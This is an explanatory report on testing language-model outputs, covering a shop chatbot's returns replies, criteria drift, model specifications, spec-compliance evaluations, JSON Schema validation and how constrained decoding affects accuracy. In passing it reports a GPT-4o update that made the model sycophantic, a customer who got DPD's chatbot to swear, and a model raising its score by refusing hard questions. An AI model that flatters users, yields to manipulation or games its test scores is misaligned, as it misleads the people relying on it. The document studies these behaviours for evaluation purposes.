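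An earlier comparison in the same study had the opposite result for JSON. Llama passed all 20 cases with the baseline prompt and 90% with the improved one. In the larger experiment, a reply normally passed only if the entire reply was valid JSON, and the baseline often failed by adding explanations or formatting marks around the data. If the earlier test was more lenient about surrounding text, that could explain the reversal. The developer of the shop's chatbot would therefore need to rerun every check after adding a line such as "be warm and helpful", and use the same checks for each prompt being compared.

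### Can developers fix a specification before testing?

So far the shop has written its requirements before looking at many outputs. Shankar and colleagues found that people often can't finish their requirements that way. They recruited nine people who had experience building language model systems and gave them EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes checks for those criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags. The participants marked its outputs as good or bad and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes, while EvalGen searched for the checks that best matched their marks.

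Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Grading outputs requires criteria but also helps people discover them.

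Some disagreements came from wording that had seemed clear. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to extract Nike at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign and so suited only the second participant. The shop's ban on blame could cause a similar dispute, since some readers might take "You bought them 40 days ago" as a reproach rather than a plain fact.

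The participants worked on one task for less than an hour, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria changed in response to the specific outputs participants saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare the process to how teachers revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors, then regrade earlier work.

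Some requirements are easier to fix in advance than others. The returns program's code determines the field names, and the shop's policy determines the 30 days, whatever the model writes. Tone requirements are more likely to need revision. Adding a requirement that everyone had overlooked is different from relaxing one because the model keeps violating it. If the shop relaxes a requirement, it should have a reason that concerns its customers, or the standard will come to reflect the model's habits. It should also regrade the old replies and test the revised requirement on replies that nobody used to revise it.

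Having a person choose the criteria can help even before this kind of revision. In a separate experiment, Shankar and colleagues compared an automatic system with EvalGen, which used criteria that a person had chosen. For 100 product descriptions, the automatic system produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad outputs. EvalGen's four checks caught 73%, and both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. For 84 outputs from medical transcripts, both systems caught only 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and the automatic system used five.

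### How model developers rank honesty and kindness

A company that trains a general-purpose model has to set priorities for many uses. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. That version is organised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's knowledge and uncertainty. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so it covers much of politeness.

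In March 2026, before this rewrite, OpenAI explained which instructions could change the model's behaviour:

| Kind of rule | Examples | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | No instruction from a developer or user |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction from a developer or user |
| Guideline-level default | Tone, style | An explicit instruction, or cues from the context |

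A customer who writes in slang may therefore get a more casual reply without asking for one. If she only seems to hope for good news, the facts should stay the same, because OpenAI did not want truthfulness to "quietly drift based on vibes". The shop needs a courteous reply with a mistake in it for its staff exercise, so it would have to ask for the mistake explicitly.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to avoid gratuitous abuse unless someone explicitly asked for it and no other rule forbade it. In one example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to "roast" him. Mocking his height and hair complies with the rule, and a polite refusal violates it. In another example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and a sarcastic answer is a violation.

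OpenAI explained in March that when honesty and warmth conflict, the model should be polite but avoid "white lies that could amount to sycophancy" and harm the user's interests. This excludes reply C, which would send the customer to the shop for nothing. It is less clear about a harmless compliment on a bad poem, since the phrase could forbid all white lies or only the damaging ones. A tester would need an example to settle it. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is stricter. It rules out white lies and true statements meant to mislead, but allows falsehoods in role-play the user has set up.

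Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules. A shop that depends on a particular tone now has more reason to specify it in its own prompt.

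### Testing models against their makers' specifications

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds some public evidence about whether models follow such documents, based on the models' behaviour and their developers' processes, but this evidence has significant gaps.

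OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec as it then stood. Each prompt has a short rubric that defines compliance for that case. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Only a single haiku complies, because the developer's instruction takes priority.

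The researchers checked the rubrics much as the shop can check its table. They wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them compliant or noncompliant, and compared the labels with the rubric results. When the two differed, the researchers looked for an error in the rubric, in how the grading model applied it, or in the human label.

GPT-5 Thinking then graded real responses from 1 to 7. It graded each response five times, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it was also the grader and may have favoured its own responses. The older models were also at a disadvantage because OpenAI had changed the Spec since training them.

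Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, because the test doesn't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. There are fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so the results are a rough survey of the whole document but a poor measure of any single rule. The prompts also describe simple, everyday situations, so they would show little about how a model treats someone trying to make it misbehave, like the customer who persuaded DPD's chatbot to swear.

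## How does a test decide whether an output has the required format?

The first property in the shop's table requires the whole reply to be a JSON object with three fields. Code can check this without a reference answer or a judge. It finds the JSON in the reply, parses it, compares the result with a schema (a description of the required fields), and then applies any rules the schema can't express.

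### Parsing the four replies

Parsing turns text into data that a program can use, and it fails if the text breaks the grammar of the format. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), which developers usually call RFC 8259, defines the grammar of JSON. A JSON text holds a single value, which can be an object, a list, a number, a string, or one of the words `true`, `false` and `null`. Strings and field names need double quotation marks, and a comma goes between two fields but not after the last one. The three words must be in lower case, so Python's `False` is an error.

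Replies A, B and C parse as JSON. Reply D doesn't, because it is a sentence without quotation marks around it. With quotation marks, D would have been valid JSON, since a string on its own is enough, though some older versions of the standard accepted only an object or a list. The returns program would still have found no `returnable` field, so "valid JSON" is too weak a requirement for the shop.

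### A schema for the headphones reply

JSON Schema is a language for stating which fields and types a JSON document must have. A short schema for the shop's reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "returnable": { "type": ["boolean", "null"] },
    "limit_days": { "type": "integer" },
    "message": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["returnable", "limit_days", "message"],
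  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`returnable` can also be null, so the model can abstain. The `required` line makes all three fields compulsory, and the last line forbids any others. A program called a validator compares the parsed reply with the schema.

| Reply | Parsing | Schema | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite, right, JSON | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: rude, right, JSON | Pass | Pass | Pass |
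| C: polite, wrong, JSON | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D: polite, right, plain text | Fail | Not reached | Fail |

The insult in B is still a string, and C's values, true and 60, have the right types. All three replies have schema conformance, meaning they parse and satisfy the schema, whether or not their values are right.

### Rules that surprise people

Some small changes to reply A have results that a developer might not expect.

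| Change to reply A | Result with the shop's schema |
|---|---|
| `"limit_days": "30"` | Fails, because the quotation marks make it a string |
| `"limit_days": 30.0` | Passes, because "integer" covers any number with a zero fractional part |
| `returnable` is missing | Fails, because a missing field is not the same as null |
| An extra field, `"refund": 20` | Fails, but would pass without the `additionalProperties` line |
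| `returnable` appears twice, first false and then true | Depends on the parser |

In a similar example from *Type-specific Keywords*, a page of the JSON Schema reference guide, 42 and 42.0 are numbers but "42" is not. Leaving the type out of a schema creates a larger gap, because *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) applies a maximum only to numbers. A schema that sets a maximum of 30 without requiring a number will therefore reject 60 but accept "60".

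JSON Schema's *object* explains that extra fields are allowed and listed fields are optional unless the schema's author specifies otherwise. Together, these defaults can hide a spelling mistake. If the shop's schema had no `required` or `additionalProperties` line, an empty object would pass, and so would a reply with the field `returnble`, because the misspelled field would count as an extra and the correct one would be optional.

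Duplicate names in a JSON object cause trouble before the schema is applied. According to Bray, software that receives them behaves unpredictably. Many programs keep only the last value, some keep every value, and others report an error. The test could therefore accept a reply that stops the returns program. The validator may miss the duplicate, because the parser has often discarded one of the values before the validator receives the data. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for a future internet standard, leaves the behaviour undefined. The shop can avoid the problem by using a parser that rejects duplicates.

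The `format` keyword is also easy to misread because by default it is only a label. If the shop adds a `purchase_date` field with the format "date", "last Tuesday" still passes. Wright and colleagues require validators to leave format checking off until a developer turns it on, and note that support varies widely, with some validators not checking formats at all. Even with checking on, a validator tests only the form of the text. It might reject an email address without an @ sign, but it doesn't check whether the address exists.

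In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested language models on thousands of real schemas with format checking turned on. One very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, received an instruction, two examples and one attempt per schema. With nothing enforcing the format, its output conformed for 90% of a set of schemas for function calls, which are requests to run a piece of software. For schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub, the rate was 65% with 10 to 30 fields, 38% with 30 to 100, and 13% with 100 to 500. Replies that took more than 40 seconds counted as failures, so length may explain part of the fall. These figures don't describe today's large models, but they are a reason not to assume that success with three fields will carry over to hundreds.

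Validators can have faults too. Geng and colleagues describe an official test suite that developers use to check them. It pairs schemas with documents already marked as valid or invalid.

### Rules outside the schema

The shop's schema could catch part of C's mistake if `"const": 30` were added to `limit_days`, which would reject 60. This is safe because the return period is the same for every customer. The right value of `returnable` depends on when the customer bought the headphones, and that date isn't in the reply. Dusseault and colleagues rule out validation that depends on anything besides the schema and the document. The test therefore needs ordinary code that takes the purchase date from the test case, counts the days and compares the result with `returnable`.

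A developer may also have to move other rules into code. Some model providers accept a schema and enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits and string lengths among the JSON Schema features it does not support, and a request that includes them returns an error. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits as supported. The shop can send each provider a schema with only the rules it supports and still validate the replies against the full schema.

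### Should a test clean up the reply first?

Models sometimes put JSON inside a code fence, which is a pair of lines with three backticks that chat programs use to display code. They may also introduce it with a sentence such as "Here is the JSON." A strict test parses the whole reply as is and rejects both. A lenient test extracts the JSON first and may repair small errors, such as a comma after the last field.

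The choice of test can change the pass rate a great deal. For example, 100 replies might include 70 that are bare JSON that fits the schema, 20 that have the same kind of JSON in a code fence, 6 that have an extra comma, and 4 that are plain sentences.

| Treatment before the schema check | Replies that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Remove code fences | 90 |
| Remove code fences and extra commas | 96 |

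Commey's conflicting JSON results for Llama 3 may be a real example of this.

The JSON standards differ on how lenient a parser should be. Bray's standard allows a parser to accept text that isn't JSON, but programs that produce JSON must follow the grammar strictly. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, by TC39, the committee responsible for the JavaScript language, recommends that software accept only conforming text. A reply that a parser accepts may therefore still break the grammar.

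The test should treat each reply as the real system would. If the returns program passes replies straight to a strict parser, the parser will reject a reply wrapped in a code fence, and the test should fail it too. If the program removes fences first, the test should use the same code to remove them. Someone choosing between models may want the pass rates both with and without fence removal, because the rate without it measures the model's own output, while the rate with it measures the model together with the software around it.

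Some repairs are riskier than others. Removing a code fence leaves the object unchanged, but extracting an object from a reply that contains both a draft and a correction can return the wrong one. Completing an unfinished object is riskier still. Suppose a model is writing "You can return the headphones if you bought them within 30 days" and its output stops after "headphones". Adding a quotation mark and a closing bracket would produce a valid object, but its text would omit the 30-day condition.

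### Refusals and truncated replies

Output stops early like this when it reaches the maximum number of tokens the developer set. A model may also refuse a request for safety reasons, which is different from telling a customer that the shop won't take her headphones back. Enforcing a schema doesn't prevent either problem.

Anthropic gives refusals priority over the schema, so a refusal may not match it, yet the request still returns status code 200, the web's usual code for success. The test therefore has to check the stop reason, a label that accompanies the reply, before parsing the reply. This label is `refusal` for a refusal and `max_tokens` for a reply that reached the length limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists another label for a reply that fills the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, and advises developers to treat that reply as truncated too.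 OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field and labels replies that reached the length limit or that a content filter interrupted.

A truncated reply can be empty. In *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that some models used the whole length limit for reasoning, the text they generate before an answer, and returned no answer.

A reply can end with a normal stop reason and still not match the required format. Developers can use the keyword `enum` to restrict a field to a list of fixed values, but Anthropic warns that its models may return one of those values with different capitalization and no error. A program that looks for "Not returnable" could then miss "Not Returnable". The test should therefore validate even replies that finished normally, and the program should ignore capitalization when it compares such values.

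The pass rate also has to include truncated replies and refusals. Suppose 100 ordinary questions about returns produce 90 conforming replies, 4 with faulty JSON, 4 truncated ones and 2 refusals. The pass rate is 90%, because the returns program can't use the other ten. Leaving out the truncated replies and refusals would raise it to 90 out of 94, or about 96%, and a model could then improve its score by refusing difficult questions more often. A test should keep all 100 in the calculation and report each kind of failure separately, because they need different remedies.

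Anthropic advises retrying with a higher limit when a reply is truncated, which makes sense if the aim is to find out what the model can do. But if the test uses the same limit as the shop's live system, a truncated reply should count as a failure, because the customer would have received it. Refusals need separate treatment when a test includes requests that the model ought to refuse, since a refusal is then the right result and the schema doesn't apply. A reply with null in `returnable` is an abstention, not this kind of refusal, and it conforms to the schema.

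### Word limits, keywords and numbered lists

Code can check many formats besides JSON, but someone has to define each rule precisely. The message in reply A has 27 words if the code splits the text at spaces, and 29 if it also splits "I'm" and "can't" at the apostrophe, so it passes a 28-word limit only by the first count. A search for "30 days" also finds "130 days". The `pattern` keyword in JSON Schema has the same problem, because it accepts a match anywhere in the text unless the pattern marks the start and end of the text. A check for a numbered list has to specify whether "1)" is allowed as well as "1." and whether other text may come before the first item.

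IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, turned rules like these into a widely used benchmark. Its prompts combine a writing task with instructions that code can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. It has a strict score and a loose one, which still counts an instruction as followed if the output fails the check only because of something like an introductory line before the answer.

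*VerIF* (2025) gave two models repeated attempts at IFEval. The share of prompts with at least one passing attempt was more than 20% higher with 64 attempts than with one, so the models could follow some instructions that they often broke. A developer can therefore check each reply with code, which takes very little compute, and ask for another if it fails.

Developers can also use such checks in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many outputs and the training strengthens whatever led to the ones that pass. This raises the question of whether the model learns to follow instructions in general or only the kinds it has practised. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench to find out, with 58 constraints that differ from those in common use for training. Most models turned out to have overfitted to a small set of constraints,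 which means that their skill did not carry over well to new ones. IFBench remained difficult even after training aimed at improving this skill. (*VerIF* also uses a benchmark called IFBench, but it is a different one, for testing methods of verification.)

IFBench covers only constraints that code can verify, and some of them may seem contrived. Its main finding still implies that a high IFEval score doesn't guarantee that a model will follow an unusual house rule, such as ending every message with the order number, so the shop has to test that rule directly.

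### Useless outputs that pass

A text can follow every formatting rule and still be worthless. Suppose the shop asks for a numbered list of three points about its policy, in no more than 20 words, including "return" and "30 days". This output passes:

```text
1. return
2. 30 days
3. return
```

The schema for the headphones reply is just as easy to satisfy:

```json
{
  "returnable": false,
  "limit_days": 0,
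  "message": ""
}
```

A minimum length for `message` would reject the empty string but accept a row of full stops. Dobslaw and colleagues therefore separate checks of syntax from checks of meaning. For a model that writes programs, one check can confirm that the output is valid Python, and another can assess whether its documentation is meaningful.

A format check has the opposite weakness to exact match. If the format is a hard requirement, a properly written check accepts every correct reply, which makes it complete in the terms Barr and colleagues use for oracles. It is far from sound, because it also accepts many useless replies that have the right format.

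## Does valid JSON mean right content, and does forcing the format change the answer?

Reply C has all the right fields but promises a return that the shop will refuse. Several research groups have measured how often models make this kind of mistake. They give a model a source, a question and a schema, then compare each value in the reply with a reference answer. Some have also tested whether enforcing the schema while the model writes makes the values better or worse.

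### Right fields, wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 text records from Wikipedia, 209 image records from PDF documents and 115 audio records from meetings. The models received the pages and recordings as text transcripts, so the test doesn't measure how well they process images or audio. In one record, the passages describe the film directors Hal Ashby, an American, and Ciro Ippolito, an Italian. The model has to list both directors with their nationalities and state whether the nationalities match.

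The main measure is Value Accuracy:

Value Accuracy = |{p ∈ G : r(p) = g(p)}| / |G|

G is the set of places in the reference answer that hold a single value, such as the first director's nationality. At place p, the reference has the value g(p) and the reply has r(p). The score is the share of reference values that the reply matches exactly. A reply that doesn't parse or breaks the schema scores zero, however many of its values are right.

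Suppose reply A were the reference answer for the headphones question. Reply B would score 2/3 because two of its three values match. C and D would both score zero, C because all its values differ and D because it isn't JSON. B loses a third because its message is worded differently from A's, not because it is rude, so a polite paraphrase would lose just as much.

The table shows the model with the highest Value Accuracy for each kind of source.

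| Source | Best model | Schema conformance | Value Accuracy | Approximate accuracy of conforming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85% |
| Images | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 68% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 28% |

The last column shows Value Accuracy divided by the conformance rate, to remove the effect of the zero scores. It is approximate because replies that lack too many expected fields also lose credit. The zero scores evidently explain little of the gap, since even conforming replies contain many values that don't match.

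Exact-match scoring probably explains more of it. "United States" fails if the reference is "American". List items have to be in the same position as in the reference, so a reply that leaves out the first item can lose credit for all the later ones. The best audio result was 46% on a measure that gives partial credit for shared words. But some mismatches are real errors. For a product whose target market was "15 to 35 years", one model returned "25 to 35", which fits the schema and looks plausible.

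Singh and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons before replying might do better. Their company, JigsawStack, makes one of the models compared, Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on audio, had helped check the reference answers.

### Other ways to compare values

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) lets the schema's author choose how to compare each field. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount can differ slightly, and an LLM judge can accept "ABC Corp" for "ABC Corporation". The benchmark also separates two errors that a single score would merge: omission, where the output leaves out a value that the document contains, and hallucination, where the output supplies a value but the reference has null.

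Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI extracted data from 35 PDF documents. Only 51% of the 210 attempts produced JSON that fitted the schema, and 4.6% of the fields passed. The share of fields that passed was low mostly because of one 369-field schema for company financial reports. It supplied 84% of all the field checks, and no model produced JSON that fitted it. Without that schema, 28.0% of the fields passed.

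When the JSON did conform, 72.9% of the fields passed, but that figure is biased upwards because easier documents were more likely to produce conforming JSON. Conformance was highest for sports results, at 90%, yet only 12.5% of those fields passed. That low pass rate exaggerates the problem, because a structural fault in a list of athletes could fail the whole list even if most of its values were right.

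Some newer systems do much better on long documents. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) built an unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, with 370 business documents and a score that ignores the order of list items. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50 pages, where general-purpose models often stopped before the end of a long list. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, a specialised product from the researchers' own company, scored 94.4% on the long documents. Across the whole benchmark it scored 95.6%, but OpenAI's Codex agent did nearly as well, with 93.6%.

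In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 open models on 995 synthetic workplace messages, such as requests for sick leave. Their score gives values three times the weight of field names, because a wrong value can corrupt later steps unnoticed. They found that the way a developer asked for JSON mattered more than model size. The methods that made weaker models' JSON more reliable also increased the number of wrong values.

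Part of that increase may come from how errors are counted. A reply that doesn't parse has no values to mark as wrong, so making the reply valid exposes errors that were already there. It is harder to tell whether enforcing a format can also create errors.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is the strictest way to enforce a format. Red Hat (2025) describes how it works in vLLM, a program for running language models. The model first computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then masks the tokens that the format doesn't allow at that point, setting their probabilities to zero. It chooses one of the remaining tokens and works out what the format allows next.

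The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software divides each by their total, Z. This is called renormalisation. For an allowed token t,

P_C(t) = P(t) / Z

where P is the model's own probability and P_C is the probability under the constraint. Suppose the model has just written `"returnable":` in reply to the headphones question. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema? | Probability after masking |
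|---|---|---|---|
| false | 0.45 | Yes | 0.53 |
| true | 0.35 | Yes | 0.41 |
| null | 0.05 | Yes | 0.06 |
| A quotation mark | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| No | 0.05 | No | 0 |

Z is 0.85 here. The mask removes the two tokens that would break the schema, but it allows both `true` and `false` and leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the model had given `true` the higher probability, masking would not have corrected it.

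### How a mask can reverse an answer

A mask filters only the next token, so it can lead the model to an answer it would rarely have given otherwise. Suppose a field allows only "refund" and "no refund". Without the mask, the model starts with "refund" 90% of the time, and in nine out of ten of those cases it continues with "refused". The other 10% of the time, it writes "no refund". The mask blocks "refused", so the model outputs "refund" 90% of the time, even though it would usually have denied the refund without the mask.

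| Text in the field | No mask | Mask at each token | Removing only complete invalid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund refused" | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| "refund" | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| "no refund" | 10% | 10% | 53% |

Without a mask, 91% of outputs deny the refund, although most of them break the format. With the mask, 90% grant it. The mask allows the first word, "refund", but then blocks "refused" and leaves only the closing quotation mark.

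The last column shows what would happen if the software could discard whole invalid texts and keep the relative probabilities the model gives the valid ones. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, explain that computing this exactly is intractable, so methods that aim for it have to approximate. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model would otherwise write "89,000", but the format forbids the comma. Once the mask blocks the comma, the model might write "890000" instead of "89000".

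Developers can avoid some of these traps when they choose the allowed values. "Approved" and "denied" would be safer here, because neither begins a phrase that means the opposite.

### Which schemas can software enforce?

Constrained decoding guarantees the format only if the software enforces the whole schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng et al.) distinguishes three kinds of coverage. A schema has declared coverage if the software accepts it without an error. It has empirical coverage if the outputs in the experiment conform to it. It has true coverage if the software allows every conforming output and blocks every other one. Nobody can establish true coverage by testing a finite number of outputs.

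Dividing empirical by declared coverage gives the compliance rate, which estimates how far a developer can rely on software that has accepted a schema. These are the results for GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields:

| Software | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
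| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the schemas but was reliable on those it accepted. It also used a different model from the four open-source programs, so its empirical coverage isn't directly comparable with theirs. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts.

The official JSON Schema test suite revealed two opposite faults. Under-constrained software allows outputs that break the schema, a fault XGrammar had in 38 of the suite's 45 categories. Over-constrained software blocks outputs that conform, which could stop a model from giving the right answer. These programs have changed since 2025, and MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a newer version of XGrammar that vLLM and other widely used systems have adopted.

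Enforcing a schema can reduce the number of valid replies when providers don't support that schema. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with the providers' own schema enforcement, conforming replies fell from 107 to 77 out of 210. Most of that drop came from a résumé schema that had produced 26 conforming replies when it was only part of the prompt, but that all three providers rejected as a constraint. Other results improved, such as GPT-5.2's pass rate on research papers, which rose from 6% to 51%.

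### Does the loss come from the prompt or the mask?

The dispute over accuracy began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. Will Kurt of dottxt, the company that develops Outlines, replied that year. According to Geng and colleagues, he attributed the losses to inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas.

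Geng and colleagues then ran three of the disputed tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with Kurt's prompts. Accuracy on school math problems was 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the software. On the other two tasks, constraints either made no difference or raised scores by up to about three points.

Turning on JSON output often changes two things at once. The prompt now asks for JSON, and a mask blocks any other output. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately by comparing free answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format, then adding a mask without changing that prompt. Across six open-weight models and three kinds of reasoning problem, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The researchers attribute the first loss to the model having to solve the problem and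 produce the structure in the same text.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and sometimes gained. They didn't lose much when software enforced JSON either. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML, another data format, so good results with one format may not carry over to another.

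Singh and colleagues found a similarly small effect on extraction from meeting transcripts. With the same prompt, enforcing the schema raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's Value Accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0% and its conformance from 86.0% to 95.6%. Most of the accuracy gain came from more replies conforming, because accuracy among conforming replies (Value Accuracy divided by conformance, as before) rose only from about 27.6% to 28.2%. The other two models they tested also changed by less than one point on this measure.

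### Valid calendar entries with the wrong length

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found much larger losses in small models that can run on a phone or laptop. The main experiment used three models with about 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models worked on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks, and either the prompt asked for JSON or the system forced the answer to follow a schema.

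| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema conformance | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, even if the JSON is faulty | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in conforming JSON | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in conforming JSON | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The fall from 19.7% to 11.0% includes right answers that a program could not have read. Among usable answers, the fall was only one point, which is within the margin of error. The last row matters more in practice, because a program can detect faulty JSON and retry, but it will act on a wrong answer that conforms to the required format.

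The averages also combine gains and losses. Usable accuracy fell by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 12.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it rose by almost 16 for SmolLM2-1.7B, which had often produced faulty JSON without a forced format.

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries conformed to the schema whether or not the software enforced it, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 faulty entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting. In one of these, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

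### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that supports the opposite view. They assume that the prompt x and the model's reasoning R are the same with and without the constraint, and that there is only one correct answer, the token string Y*, which the constraint allows.

Without a mask, the probability of Y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a mask, the software divides each of these by the total for the allowed tokens at that step, Z₁ to Z_T. Therefore

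P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by the Zs can't lower the probability of the correct answer, Y*. That probability rises if the mask removes any token with a positive probability on the way to Y*.

For example, suppose a correct answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, for an overall probability of 0.4. If the mask removes tokens with a total probability of 0.2 at the first step and nothing at the second, the answer's probability rises to 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

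Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models, keeping the prompt and required format the same within each comparison. One task was to join the last letters of four names. They first required the output to be a JSON object (a format constraint), then also required the answer to have exactly four letters (a validity constraint).

| Model, answering in JSON | No constraint | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
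|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

The format constraint made no difference to Qwen3-8B but greatly helped the other two models. The gains depend on the researchers' strict rule of counting JSON inside a code fence as a failure. A test that removed code fences first, as some real systems do, would probably find a smaller improvement.

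The validity constraint also corrected an answer in one example. A model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint made it add the missing letter. This benefit came from specifying the answer's length, which goes beyond enforcing JSON.

### What the proof leaves out

The refund example satisfies the proof even though the mask reverses most of the answers. The correct string is "no refund", and its probability is 10% with or without the mask. "Refund refused" has the right meaning but the wrong format, so it already counts as a failure in the proof. Replacing it with "refund" is still a failure, but a worse one for the shop, because its software would pay out the money.

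The proof also works when there is more than one correct string. It applies to each one that the constraint allows, so their combined probability can't fall either. The constraint can still lower accuracy by blocking other strings that the test would have accepted. This could explain much of the drop from 19.7% to 11.0% in Ray's main experiment, since the 19.7% includes right answers in faulty JSON.

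Assuming that the format leaves the model's reasoning unchanged is a stronger assumption. A schema with room only for an answer may stop a model from working through the problem first, and one with a field for reasoning may change what the model writes there. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraining the reasoning can help or hurt. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in their tests, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

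### Does the proof cover the calendar result?

The calendar entries are a harder case, because faulty JSON can't explain the loss. All the entries conformed without enforcement, and 91.5% were right.

If the software always chose the most likely token, as it does at temperature 0, the mask would not change any entry that already satisfied the grammar. Each token in such an entry was allowed and was the most likely choice, so it would still be the most likely after the software removed others. Enforcement should have left accuracy at 91.5%. Random sampling would make little difference, because the mask has almost nothing to remove when a model almost never breaks the format.

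Something besides an exact mask for the schema must therefore have changed. One possibility is the order of the fields, which a validator ignores but constrained decoding software may require to match the schema. Ray's schema puts the date and start time before the duration, whereas the request gives the duration first. An entry that followed the request's order would have conformed to the schema, but such a mask would have blocked it.

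Spacing could have a similar effect. JSON allows spaces and line breaks between fields, but the software that enforces the format may permit only one layout. This restriction can change how the text divides into tokens, and a small model may then give different probabilities to the digits that follow.

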